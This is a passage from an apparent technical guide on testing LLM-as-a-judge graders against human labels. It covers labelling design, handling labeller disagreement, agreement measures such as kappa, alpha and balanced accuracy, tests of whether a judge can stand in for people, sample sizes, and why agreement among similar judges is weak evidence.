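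Even so, most ratings may end up at one end of the scale. In SummEval, a dataset of summaries rated by people, 88% of fluency ratings and 89% of consistency ratings are 5 out of 5, according to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Such ratings have the same weakness as a test set of mostly sound outputs, and a finer scale would not help.

Another option is to replace the scale with many small pass-or-fail requirements. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) did this for briefs that set out a military planning problem. Experts wrote 1,257 requirements for ten scenarios, each covering one point that a grader could check using only the brief. They would split a requirement to "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" in two, so that graders don't have to argue about how to score a brief that does only one of these. The list also exposes omissions,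 which made up about 60% of the cases in which a brief lacked something it should have contained. However, experts have to write between 74 and 170 requirements per scenario, and the list can still have gaps, as the HealthBench rubrics did.

### Whole answers or marked passages

Labellers can also mark the exact words that are wrong. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers looked for cultural and language errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice that models had written for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One kind of error is putting a character in a coffee shop in a story set in Bangladesh, where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. For each error, the labellers highlighted the passage, classified the error as cultural or linguistic, rated how serious it was and explained the problem. The dataset contains 7,470 marked passages.

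The researchers drew up seven cultural and linguistic categories, plus one for errors of logic, and had a model sort the annotators' explanations into them. This kept the labelling simple, because the annotators did not have to learn a detailed list of error types. On a sample of 191 errors, the model agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 between the model and people and 0.59 between people. Using a model does make the categories less certain than the marks themselves.

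As with *FindTheFlaws*, such marks let a tester check whether a judge has found the actual error. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the marked errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged matched a marked error. Two people rarely highlight the same words, so the researchers counted two passages as a match if the shared words made up more than 20% of all the words in the two passages combined.

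Labelling whole sentences avoids having to decide where an error begins and ends. But most sentences contain no errors, so Claude Opus 4.7 could classify 85% of sentences correctly while finding only 24% of the ones with an error.

Neither method handles omissions well, because there are no wrong words to mark. In *JuICE*, annotators marked nearby text instead, such as a list of Indonesia's minority religions that left out Catholicism and Confucianism. The six best judges found only 19% to 31% of the passages marked for missing cultural context. A list of required points is probably a better way to check for omissions.

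### Who labels, and what they see

The expertise that labellers need depends on the criterion. A careful reader can check whether a citation supports a sentence, but it may take a doctor to spot a wrong dose. *JuICE* required annotators to have spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. But most of them were young and came from universities, and the researchers accept that other people might have noticed different errors.

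With two labellers per output, a tester can see where they disagree but not who is right. A third labeller guarantees a majority on any pass-or-fail question. With four, the tester can compare each labeller with the majority of the other three, although the four may split evenly. With six, the tester can divide them into two panels, using one to find the disputed outputs and the other to measure agreement on them.

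People should label separately from one another and without seeing the judge's verdicts. It also matters whether they have the same information as the judge. In the MA-Bench study, planners checked the judge by grading briefs without the source documents, because the judge did not have them either. If the planners had seen the documents, a disagreement might only have shown that the judge lacked information.

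*JuICE* stopped using blind labelling in its second stage. Two people and two models first marked errors in each response independently. Each person then reviewed the errors marked by the other person and the models, and the researchers kept an error only if every human reviewer accepted it. Depending on the country and language, annotators agreed with 64% to 87% of the errors marked by the other person and 84% to 93% of those marked by a model. Perhaps the models marked more obvious errors, or perhaps their confident explanations swayed the reviewers.

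The models filled gaps, marking an average of 4.9 and 3.3 errors per response, compared with 2.3 for people. But labels that start as a model's suggestions favour judges that resemble that model, so the researchers also reported results for the errors that people had found. No judge caught more than 48% of those.

### When one flaw affects the other labels

Separate criteria are of little use if a labeller's general impression determines all the scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues had models write outputs in more and less assertive versions, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people thought they saw.

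Language models have a similar weakness. In an experiment in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), language models assessed business models, and adding a line such as "Peter Thiel backs this model" to the prompt shifted the results by 12 to 13 percentage points. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, people's scores for simplicity and for preserving the meaning had a correlation of 0.25, while language models' scores had correlations above 0.8. Labels from a larger model are therefore a poor substitute for human ones when testing whether a judge can tell the criteria apart.

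An obvious flaw may also distract labellers from a subtler one. In *JuICE*, 70% of the errors people found in American English responses required cultural interpretation, compared with only 36% in Bengali responses, where plain language mistakes were common. The researchers suggest that these mistakes may have drawn attention away from the cultural errors, although they had already used a model to correct the grammar of every response. The mix of errors may also have differed between the two sets of responses.

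As a precaution, labellers can score one criterion at a time across many outputs instead of filling in all the scores for an answer at once. The set can also include a few outputs like the Pluto answer, where only one score should drop, to check whether labellers lower the others too. Some correlation between criteria is natural, since a poor answer is often poor in several ways.

### How disagreement can flatter a judge

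Good definitions and qualified labellers do not guarantee agreement. In the MA-Bench study, four trained military planners each judged the same 190 items as pass or fail. Kappa between pairs of planners ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.43, and the planners split two against two on 26 items. The wording caused some of the disagreement. For requirements that named a mistake, "pass" meant that the brief had made the mistake, and both the planners and the judge agreed less on these. The researchers later found 13 that were worded the wrong way round. Other disagreements presumably reflected differences of professional opinion.

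The judge's kappa with the planners' majority verdict was 0.54, higher than the planners' 0.43 with one another. A majority verdict is easier to agree with than a single person's because individual quirks have less effect on it, so this gap doesn't show that the judge grades better than an expert. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared each planner with the majority of the other three, the planners averaged 0.52 and the judge 0.46.

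He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied this effect in three software engineering datasets. Researchers often combine several ratings into one pooled label, such as the median. If three people rate a code summary 2, 3 and 4, the pooled label is 3. A judge that gives a 3 matches that label exactly, even though no two of the people agree. For a fair comparison, He, Shan and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings.

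The table shows agreement on two tasks: rating how well a commit message (a programmer's note on a code change) explains the reason for the change, and rating how readable a piece of code is. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also accounts for how far apart two ratings are.

| Ratings | Judge with pooled label | People with one another | One person with the rest, pooled |
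|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, all 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, the most disputed half | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Code readability, all 124 snippets | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The last column gives a fairer comparison than the first two, where the judge seems to beat people in every row. In the last column, the judge falls behind people on both full datasets, though the difference for readability could be due to chance. On the disputed commit messages, GPT-4 leads by 0.06, which could also be due to chance. When the researchers instead compared GPT-4 with individual raters, it had a small but statistically significant advantage.

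Testing on disputed items can also make a judge look better than it is. On code summaries where the raters disagreed about the content, GPT-4 Turbo stayed well ahead of them even with the fairer comparison. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and picked the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. This person also appeared to beat the other two, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30. The other two were bound to score badly on summaries chosen because they disagreed, so almost anyone else would have looked better.

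Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored 0.03 to 0.30 below the human comparison on all nine combinations of dataset, criterion and programming language. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better than those judges. At least for software, more capable models evidently do not always come closer to people's ratings on subjective criteria.

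### Items with more than one defensible label

When people disagree about a label, there is sometimes no right answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish three reasons why people's labels vary. People may interpret the item differently, they may make a mistake, or they may consider several labels reasonable when the form allows only one. Most datasets record only the final choice, so the data don't show which reason applies.

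Suppose ten people read a sarcastic comment and all think that both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels. When they have to choose one, seven pick "not toxic". Majority vote, the usual way to pool labels, makes "not toxic" the correct answer, so a judge that answers "toxic" counts as wrong, although all ten people would have accepted it. Moderators who want to remove anything readers could reasonably call toxic might prefer that judge.

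Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people to select every label they consider reasonable. Alternatively, the form can include a "maybe" option, with an instruction to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" would be acceptable. "Maybe" differs from "not applicable" in GroUSE, which means that the criterion does not apply to the answer.

The choice of method can change which judge is selected. The researchers had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected when they allowed for several reasonable labels. This result comes from one dataset, and toxicity is highly subjective, so the loss may be much smaller for something like missing citations. The researchers also assume that all labelers make mistakes at the same rate, which is unlikely when experts and novices label together.

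### Settling disputes or keeping them

Many researchers treat disagreement between labellers as noise and try to remove it. For *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two of the authors labelled 100 generated texts on four criteria. They disagreed on at least one criterion for 47 of the texts, and discussed those until they agreed. The automated judge matched the final labels 99% of the time for sentiment and 97% for topic, but only 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. Before the discussion, the two labellers had also agreed less with each other on formality and fluency. *Play Favorites* also finds that judges are closer to people on the criteria where people agree, though it attributes this partly to uneven ratings.

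Averaging is quicker than discussion. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used the rounded mean of three ratings as the correct score for chatbot replies. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 then become a 2, which nobody gave. Requiring everyone to agree, as in *JuICE*, leaves only errors that people are sure about. But if a judge flags a real error that the reviewers disagreed about, it will look like a false alarm.

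The opposing view is that disagreement between raters is information about the task and should be kept in the labels. He and colleagues recommend publishing every individual rating, reporting results separately for agreed and disputed items, and having people grade the disputed items even once an automated judge is grading the rest.

They also propose a score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that gives disputed items less weight. A judge scores 0 if it does no better than random ratings and 1 if it agrees with individual people as closely as they agree with one another. Each item's weight is the average distance between people's ratings and random ratings, minus the average distance between different people's ratings, with a minimum of zero.

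He and colleagues illustrate this with three items on a five-point scale where all scores are equally common. Ratings of 5, 5 and 5 get a weight of 2. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get 0 because they are further apart than random ratings would be. A judge that gives the first two items a 4 has a score of 0.60, whatever it gives the third. The weighting avoids penalising a judge over items that people cannot agree on, but the score therefore doesn't measure how the judge handles those items.

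Which view is right depends on why people disagree, so it helps to have labellers write a brief reason for each label. If one person simply missed a wrong number, discussion should correct the label. If the instructions were ambiguous, as with the reversed requirements in MA-Bench, the tester should rewrite them and have people label the affected items again. If both labels remain defensible after that, the tester should record both as acceptable, because forcing a consensus would hide the dispute. The original labels are worth keeping in every case, because they are needed to work out later how well a person would have done on the same test.

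## Measuring agreement between judge and humans

Once people have labelled the outputs, the tester runs the judge on the same outputs and counts how often its verdicts match theirs. Suppose people found 40 of 200 outputs flawed. Two judges, A and B (not the pair in the example from Collot and colleagues), then grade all 200. For comparison, a third "judge" passes everything without reading it.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Passes everything |
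|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Flaws missed | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| False alarms | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Sound outputs passed | 152 | 156 | 160 |

Raw agreement is the number of flaws caught plus the number of sound outputs passed, divided by the total. This is (32 + 152) / 200 = 92% for A, (16 + 156) / 200 = 86% for B, and 160 / 200 = 80% for the judge that passes everything. B's raw agreement is only six points lower than A's, even though B misses more than half of the flaws.

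### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the usual name in machine learning for the detection rate when "flawed" is the positive class. It is 32/40 = 0.80 for A and 16/40 = 0.40 for B. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = flaws caught / (flaws caught + false alarms)

If judge A raises 40 alarms and judge B raises 20, and 80% of each judge's alarms are correct, both have the same precision. Precision matters most when somebody has to act on every alarm, while recall matters most when a missed flaw does real damage.

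F1 combines the two in a single figure, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × flaws caught / (2 × flaws caught + false alarms + flaws missed)

F1 is 64/80 = 0.80 for A and 32/60 = 0.53 for B. The formula leaves out the number of sound outputs the judge passed, so F1 suits a search for something rare, where that number doesn't matter. But the score depends on which class counts as positive, and it means little unless the report identifies that class. With "sound" as the positive class, F1 rises to 0.95 for A and 0.92 for B, and even the judge that passes everything gets 0.89.

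### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, one for each class:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + share of sound outputs passed) / 2

A's balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875, and B's is (0.40 + 0.975) / 2 = 0.69. A judge that passes everything gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, as does one that fails everything. The share of flawed outputs in the test set doesn't affect the score, since each rate is calculated from one class only.

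Collot and colleagues prefer this measure because it reflects the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, known in medical testing as Youden's J. J is 0.75 for A and 0.375 for B, and balanced accuracy is simply (J + 1) / 2. (J is also the share of cases in which the judge applies the criteria in the leniency model from *Judging the Judges*.)

The argument rests on how a judge distorts a flaw rate:

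measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If a new version of a product cuts the true rate from 20% to 10%, the rate measured by A falls 7.5 points, from 20% to 12.5%, and the rate measured by B falls 3.75 points, from 10% to 6.25%. Each measured drop is J times the true drop of 10 points, so a judge with a higher J makes real differences between models easier to see.

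Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with randomly drawn error rates. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked five models in 75% of the simulations, compared with 68% for raw agreement and 62% for F1. Drawing error rates at random produces some very bad judges, so the gaps may well differ among real candidates.

One of the two real cases that Collot and colleagues give is less convincing. On a test set with 200 flawed and 800 sound outputs, one judge caught 50 flaws and raised 20 false alarms, while the other caught 40 and raised none. They call the first judge better because its balanced accuracy is 0.61, against 0.60 for the second. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and many teams would prefer the judge with no false alarms. Their argument also depends on the judge making errors at the same rate on every model's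 outputs, which it won't do if it favours models related to itself.

### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who label at random still agree on some outputs, especially if both pass most of them. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each flagged as many outputs as before but picked them at random. People and A each flag 20% of the outputs. By chance, both would flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the outputs and both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68%. Kappa for A is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75.

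B flags only 10%, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.80, exactly its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. (Norman and colleagues call the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation" and report it for 21 judges.)

Collot and colleagues object that kappa measures how consistently two raters label, while a tester wants to know how often the judge is right. They argue that there is no reason to correct for chance when the correct answer is known. This is persuasive for planted flaws, but the "correct answer" for natural flaws is the opinion of a few people who disagree among themselves. Kappa is useful there because a tester can also compute it between two people, which shows how much agreement the task allows.

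### Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Kappa compares two raters who have labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also works with three or more raters, with missing labels and with numerical scales:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from the pool of all ratings differ. In the example, people and judge A together produce 400 ratings, of which 80 are "flawed". Two random ratings from that pool differ 32% of the time, while A and the people differ on 8% of outputs, so alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.75. Norman and colleagues treat alpha and kappa as identical for two raters and unordered labels. This is nearly right, but the gap between them grows when the raters flag outputs at different rates. Judge B has a kappa of 0.46 and an alpha of 0.45, while the judge that passes everything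 has a kappa of 0 and an alpha of −0.11.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For pass-or-fail labels, the estimate is 2 × m × (1 − m), where m is the average of the two raters' flagging rates. For A, m is 0.2, so chance agreement is 0.32 and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.32) / 0.68 = 0.88.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
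| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | undefined |
| Recall (detection rate) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| F1 for "flawed" | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.75 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

### When flaws become rare

Suppose that A keeps its detection rate of 80% and its false-alarm rate of 5%, but the share of flawed outputs changes.

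| Share of outputs that are flawed | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Statisticians call it the kappa paradox when raw agreement rises while kappa falls sharply. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in court judgments, explains that when nearly all ratings fall into one category, chance agreement comes close to observed agreement, so tiny changes in either can change kappa a lot, even pushing it below zero. The study found a linearly weighted kappa of 0.91 on a measure where the two annotators' values were well spread.

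When only 1% of outputs are flawed, judge A's low kappa is still somewhat informative, because only 14% of the outputs A flags are actually flawed. But A has not become a worse judge. Two kappas are comparable only if their test sets contain similar shares of flawed outputs.

Some researchers switch to AC1 for this reason. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-4o's and people's judgments of which documents are relevant to a search, a task where most documents are irrelevant. Kappa fell towards zero in the most lopsided groups of documents, while AC1 still varied, so the study used AC1 as its main measure.

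However, AC1 is a poor measure for a judge that has to find flaws. The judge that passes everything gets 0.76 in the 200-output example, and if only 1% of outputs were flawed it would get 0.99, more than A's 0.94. Readers may also overestimate the agreement a high AC1 shows, since many know the verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that those labels do not apply to AC1.

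*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* accounts for rare labels by reporting raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha, so readers can see whether a low kappa or alpha comes from real disagreement or from lopsided labels. Publishing the four counts from the first table is even better, because readers can calculate every other measure from them.

### Scores

With marks from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger penalties to larger differences:

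weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Linear weights use the distance between the two marks as the penalty, so a four-point disagreement is penalized four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Quadratic weights use the square of the distance, so the four-point disagreement is penalized sixteen times as much.

Correlation measures something else, namely whether the judge's marks rise and fall with people's. For each output, Pearson's correlation takes the judge's distance from its own average and the people's distance from theirs:

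Pearson's r = sum of (judge's distance × people's distance) / √(sum of judge's distances² × sum of people's distances²)

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of marks. If people mark four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge marking out of ten gives them 2, 3, 4 and 10, the order is the same, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's is 0.90 because the judge's marks are unevenly spaced. Spearman's is the better choice when only the order matters, or when the gap between a 2 and a 3 may not mean the same as the gap between a 4 and a 5.

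Neither correlation measures leniency. If people award equal numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s, and a judge always gives one point more, both correlations are the same as if the judge had matched the human scores exactly.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Identical marks | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 |
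| Spearman's correlation | 1.00 |

This judge ranks the outputs perfectly, but if an output needs a 4 to pass, the judge passes half of them while people pass a quarter. The average difference between the judge's marks and people's, here +1, shows this leniency and should be reported with any correlation. Quadratic weights also hide much of the leniency, so a report should include the weights used.

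*Judging the Judges* found the same pattern in real judges, which marked nine models' answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Mistral 7B, a small open model, agreed only moderately with people on individual answers, scoring 0.66 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa. Yet it ranked the nine models in almost the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. A program that only checked whether the answer contained the reference answer reached 0.99. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so they were probably not hard to rank. A judge like this may be good enough for a leaderboard, but it can't reliably decide whether a particular answer is correct.

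Correlations usually compare the judge with the average of several people's marks, and those averages can suggest distinctions that people often wouldn't make when comparing the outputs directly. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*, had people compare pairs of summaries that had already been marked. When the original averages were a whole point apart, such as 1 and 2, the new comparisons confirmed the order 88% of the time. When one average was a fractional value produced by averaging, such as 1⅓ against 1, they confirmed it only 42% of the time.

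The choice of measure can also change which judge ranks first. Hu and colleagues compared seven models from 2024 as judges of summaries. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, came first on Spearman's correlation and second on linearly weighted kappa, but fifth at correctly ordering two summaries of neighbouring quality. Gemma 2 27B came first on this ordering test and fifth on weighted kappa. All seven models ordered between 81% and 84% of the neighbouring pairs correctly, so several of the gaps were tiny. Hu and colleagues suggest using weighted kappa when sorting outputs into broad grades, such as when selecting training data, and the ordering test when choosing between similar answers.

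### Paired sound and flawed versions

If every flawed output has a sound original, a tester can check whether the flaw lowers the score:

drop rate = pairs in which the flawed version scores lower / all pairs

Suppose a judge grades 40 pairs, and the flawed version scores lower in 26, the same in 10 and higher in 4. The drop rate is 26/40 = 65%. Farrow and colleagues counted ties as half in some of their medical tests, which here would give (26 + 5) / 40 = 78%, so published figures should come with an explanation of how ties were counted.

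A drop in score is easier to achieve than a detection. If the pass mark is 7, a judge that gives the original 9 and the flawed version 8 has lowered the score but still passed the flawed version. Scores can also drop by chance. A judge that assigned whole marks from 1 to 10 at random would give the flawed version a lower score in 45% of pairs. The drop rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate for control edits.

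*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing judges, reports both agreement with labels and the drop rate, which it calls the "degradation detection rate". It also measures how much verdicts vary when the judge grades the same unedited items several times. On school maths problems, where the judge passes or fails each answer, Google's small open Gemma 3 4B matched about 91% of the correctness labels. But when a model degraded answers that Gemma had passed, Gemma changed its verdict only 9% to 10% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched 98% of the labels. It changed its verdict on 49% of the answers degraded by Qwen 3.8 Max and 68% of those degraded by Kimi K3, so the drop rate depends on the planted flaws as well as the judge.

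The tolerance for small changes also affects how reliable a judge appears. In one of Hassell and colleagues' tests with marks out of ten, a one-point change after a harmless edit counted as no change, while a one-point drop after a degradation counted as a detection. A judge whose marks vary randomly by a point would appear to do well with both kinds of edit. Using the same threshold for both avoids this problem.

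### Can the judge stand in for a person?

None of these measures has a natural pass mark, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.6, for example, is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* instead compares the judge with one of the human annotators, checking whether the judge represents the remaining annotators about as well as that person does.

The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items labelled by all of them. The tester leaves out one annotator and compares that person and the judge with the remaining annotators. On each item, whichever is closer to the others scores a point, and both score if they are equally close. The tester then uses a significance test to compare the share of items on which each scored, after deducting an allowance from the person's share because human labels cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15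 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The tester repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge is closer than a trained annotator on 10 of 100 items, the annotator is closer on 14, and they tie on 76. The judge's share is (10 + 76) / 100 = 0.86 and the annotator's is (14 + 76) / 100 = 0.90. The judge is slightly worse, but the allowance lowers the annotator's share to 0.75, so the judge wins (p is about 0.01 before the correction). With only 50 items in the same proportions, p would be about 0.06 and the judge would not win. A judge that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute given its price, but it may still be worse than a person.

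The judge's average share over all annotators is also a score for comparing judges. In this example, the score would be 0.86 if the other annotators gave the same result.

When flaws are rare, the test can pass a judge that never finds any. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 items, 10 of which are flawed. A judge that marks every item as sound ties with each expert on 90 items and loses on 10. It scores 0.90 to each expert's 1.00, and it passes because the gap is smaller than the allowance of 0.2. Something similar happened with SummEval's consistency ratings, nearly all of which are 5s. The open model Mistral 7B, which also gave mostly 5s, was the only one of six models to pass. *The Alternative Annotator Test* suggests giving more weight to items with rare labels. A tester can also use a set with more flawed outputs.

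*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) revises the method so that different people can label different items. For each item, a program draws three human labels, then makes a second set by replacing one of them with the judge's label. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for both sets and repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, the disagreement is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

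Alpha corrects for chance, so this version catches the judge that passes everything. With the three experts who always agree, that judge lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.46, and this version allows no fall.

Omar and colleagues also used one image classification dataset with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, the allowance grows as people disagree more, and in simulations even random labels sometimes passed when people's alpha was below 0.1. They recommend the test only where people's alpha is at least 0.2.

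Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They passed in 95 when each judge used whichever prompt worked best, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the prompts were chosen on the test data. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with its best prompts. The open model Gemma 3 12B passed on 8 of 17, as many as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Success depended heavily on the task. For example, every text judge passed at identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating persuasiveness.

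### How many outputs are enough

Judge A caught 32 of 40 flaws, but another 40 flawed outputs from the same source would probably give a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate is:

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of items)

For a detection rate of 0.80 and 40 flawed outputs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 0.12, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.68 and 0.92. Testing ten times as many flawed outputs (400) cuts the margin only by a factor of about three, to 0.04.

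The precision of the detection rate depends on the number of flawed outputs, not the size of the whole set. If 20% of outputs are flawed, a tester needs 2,000 labelled outputs to get 400 flawed ones. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate precisely because most outputs are sound. A's false-alarm rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, based on 160 sound outputs.

The formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If a judge passes all nine tests of one type in GroUSE, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, puts the true rate between 70% and 100%. Results for individual criteria or error types need the most caution because each is based on only a fraction of the outputs.

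Two judges are easier to compare when they have graded the same outputs, because the tester can ignore every output on which they agreed. Suppose judge A caught 18 flaws that judge B missed, and B caught 2 that A missed. If the judges were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen less than once in a thousand tests. A split of 5 to 3 would be almost no evidence of which judge is better.

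In simulations by Collot and colleagues, more labels improved the choice of judge up to about 1,000 to 2,000 labels and made little difference after that. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough for their test of whether a judge is an acceptable substitute for humans. But 100 items would leave a wide margin of error on the judge's detection rate, especially if only a fifth of them were flawed.

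### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Several judges may agree because they make the same mistakes, which is quite possible for models with similar training data. Their agreement is therefore not enough reason to trust them without human labels, even though those labels are expensive.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, examined this with 42 judges and answers in Indian languages. Their clearest results come from 1,182 answers about health, money and everyday life, each rated by three people and five judges: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the average correlation for pairs of judges, pairs of people, and pairs with one of each.

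| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucination (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but agreement between a judge and a person was only 58% and 66% of the agreement between two people. Random error cannot explain this gap. If judges and people measured the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a person should be the square root of the judge-judge correlation times the person-person correlation, or about 0.36 for both criteria. The actual correlations were lower, so the judges seem to share a standard that differs from the people's.

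Task quality, which depends on requirements a rater can check, came much closer, at 88% of the human level. That fits the idea that judges are more reliable when an answer can be verified, but task quality is the only such criterion in the study.

Averaging more judges has limited benefit because it removes their individual errors but not the ones they share. For acceptable language, the average of all five judges correlated at about 0.38 with the mean of two people's ratings, compared with 0.43 for a third person. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would not match the third person. For task quality, two judges were enough to do so.

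The 58% and 66% figures come from five large models, so they may not apply to the other 37 judges or to small models. The gap was even wider in a separate test of 14 judges on medical advice, where agreement on which of two answers was better had a kappa of 0.45 between judges and 0.13 between judges and people. However, that dataset pooled its annotators' labels, so we can't tell how well they agreed with one another. The gap also varied by language, from large in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu.

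Ariel and Laban (2026) found no such gap in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, where they rated 4,134 pieces of advice by how far reassurance had displaced practical help. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2, agreed with each other at a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.61, and with the average human rating at 0.64 and 0.57 respectively. Agreement between the judges was a fair guide to their agreement with people here, but Ariel and Laban could only know that because they had rated all the responses themselves.

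## Running the test: format, order and repetition

Once the outputs have labels and the tester has chosen the measures, the tester can run the judge. The wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and the treatment of garbled replies can each change the result, so the tester should settle all three before the first scored run.

### Before the first scored run

The tester first sets aside some labelled outputs for writing the grading prompt, as GroUSE does with its tenth set. Repeatedly rewording a prompt after seeing its mistakes on the test items fits it to those items, so its score will be higher on them than on new ones. Flawed versions of the same answer belong in the same set, because a prompt tuned on one will probably catch the others.

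Once the prompt works, the tester keeps it fixed, along with the model version, the scoring scale, the limit on reply length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Hosted services can make this difficult. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) accessed three of their four judges through a service that sets the temperature itself and doesn't report it.

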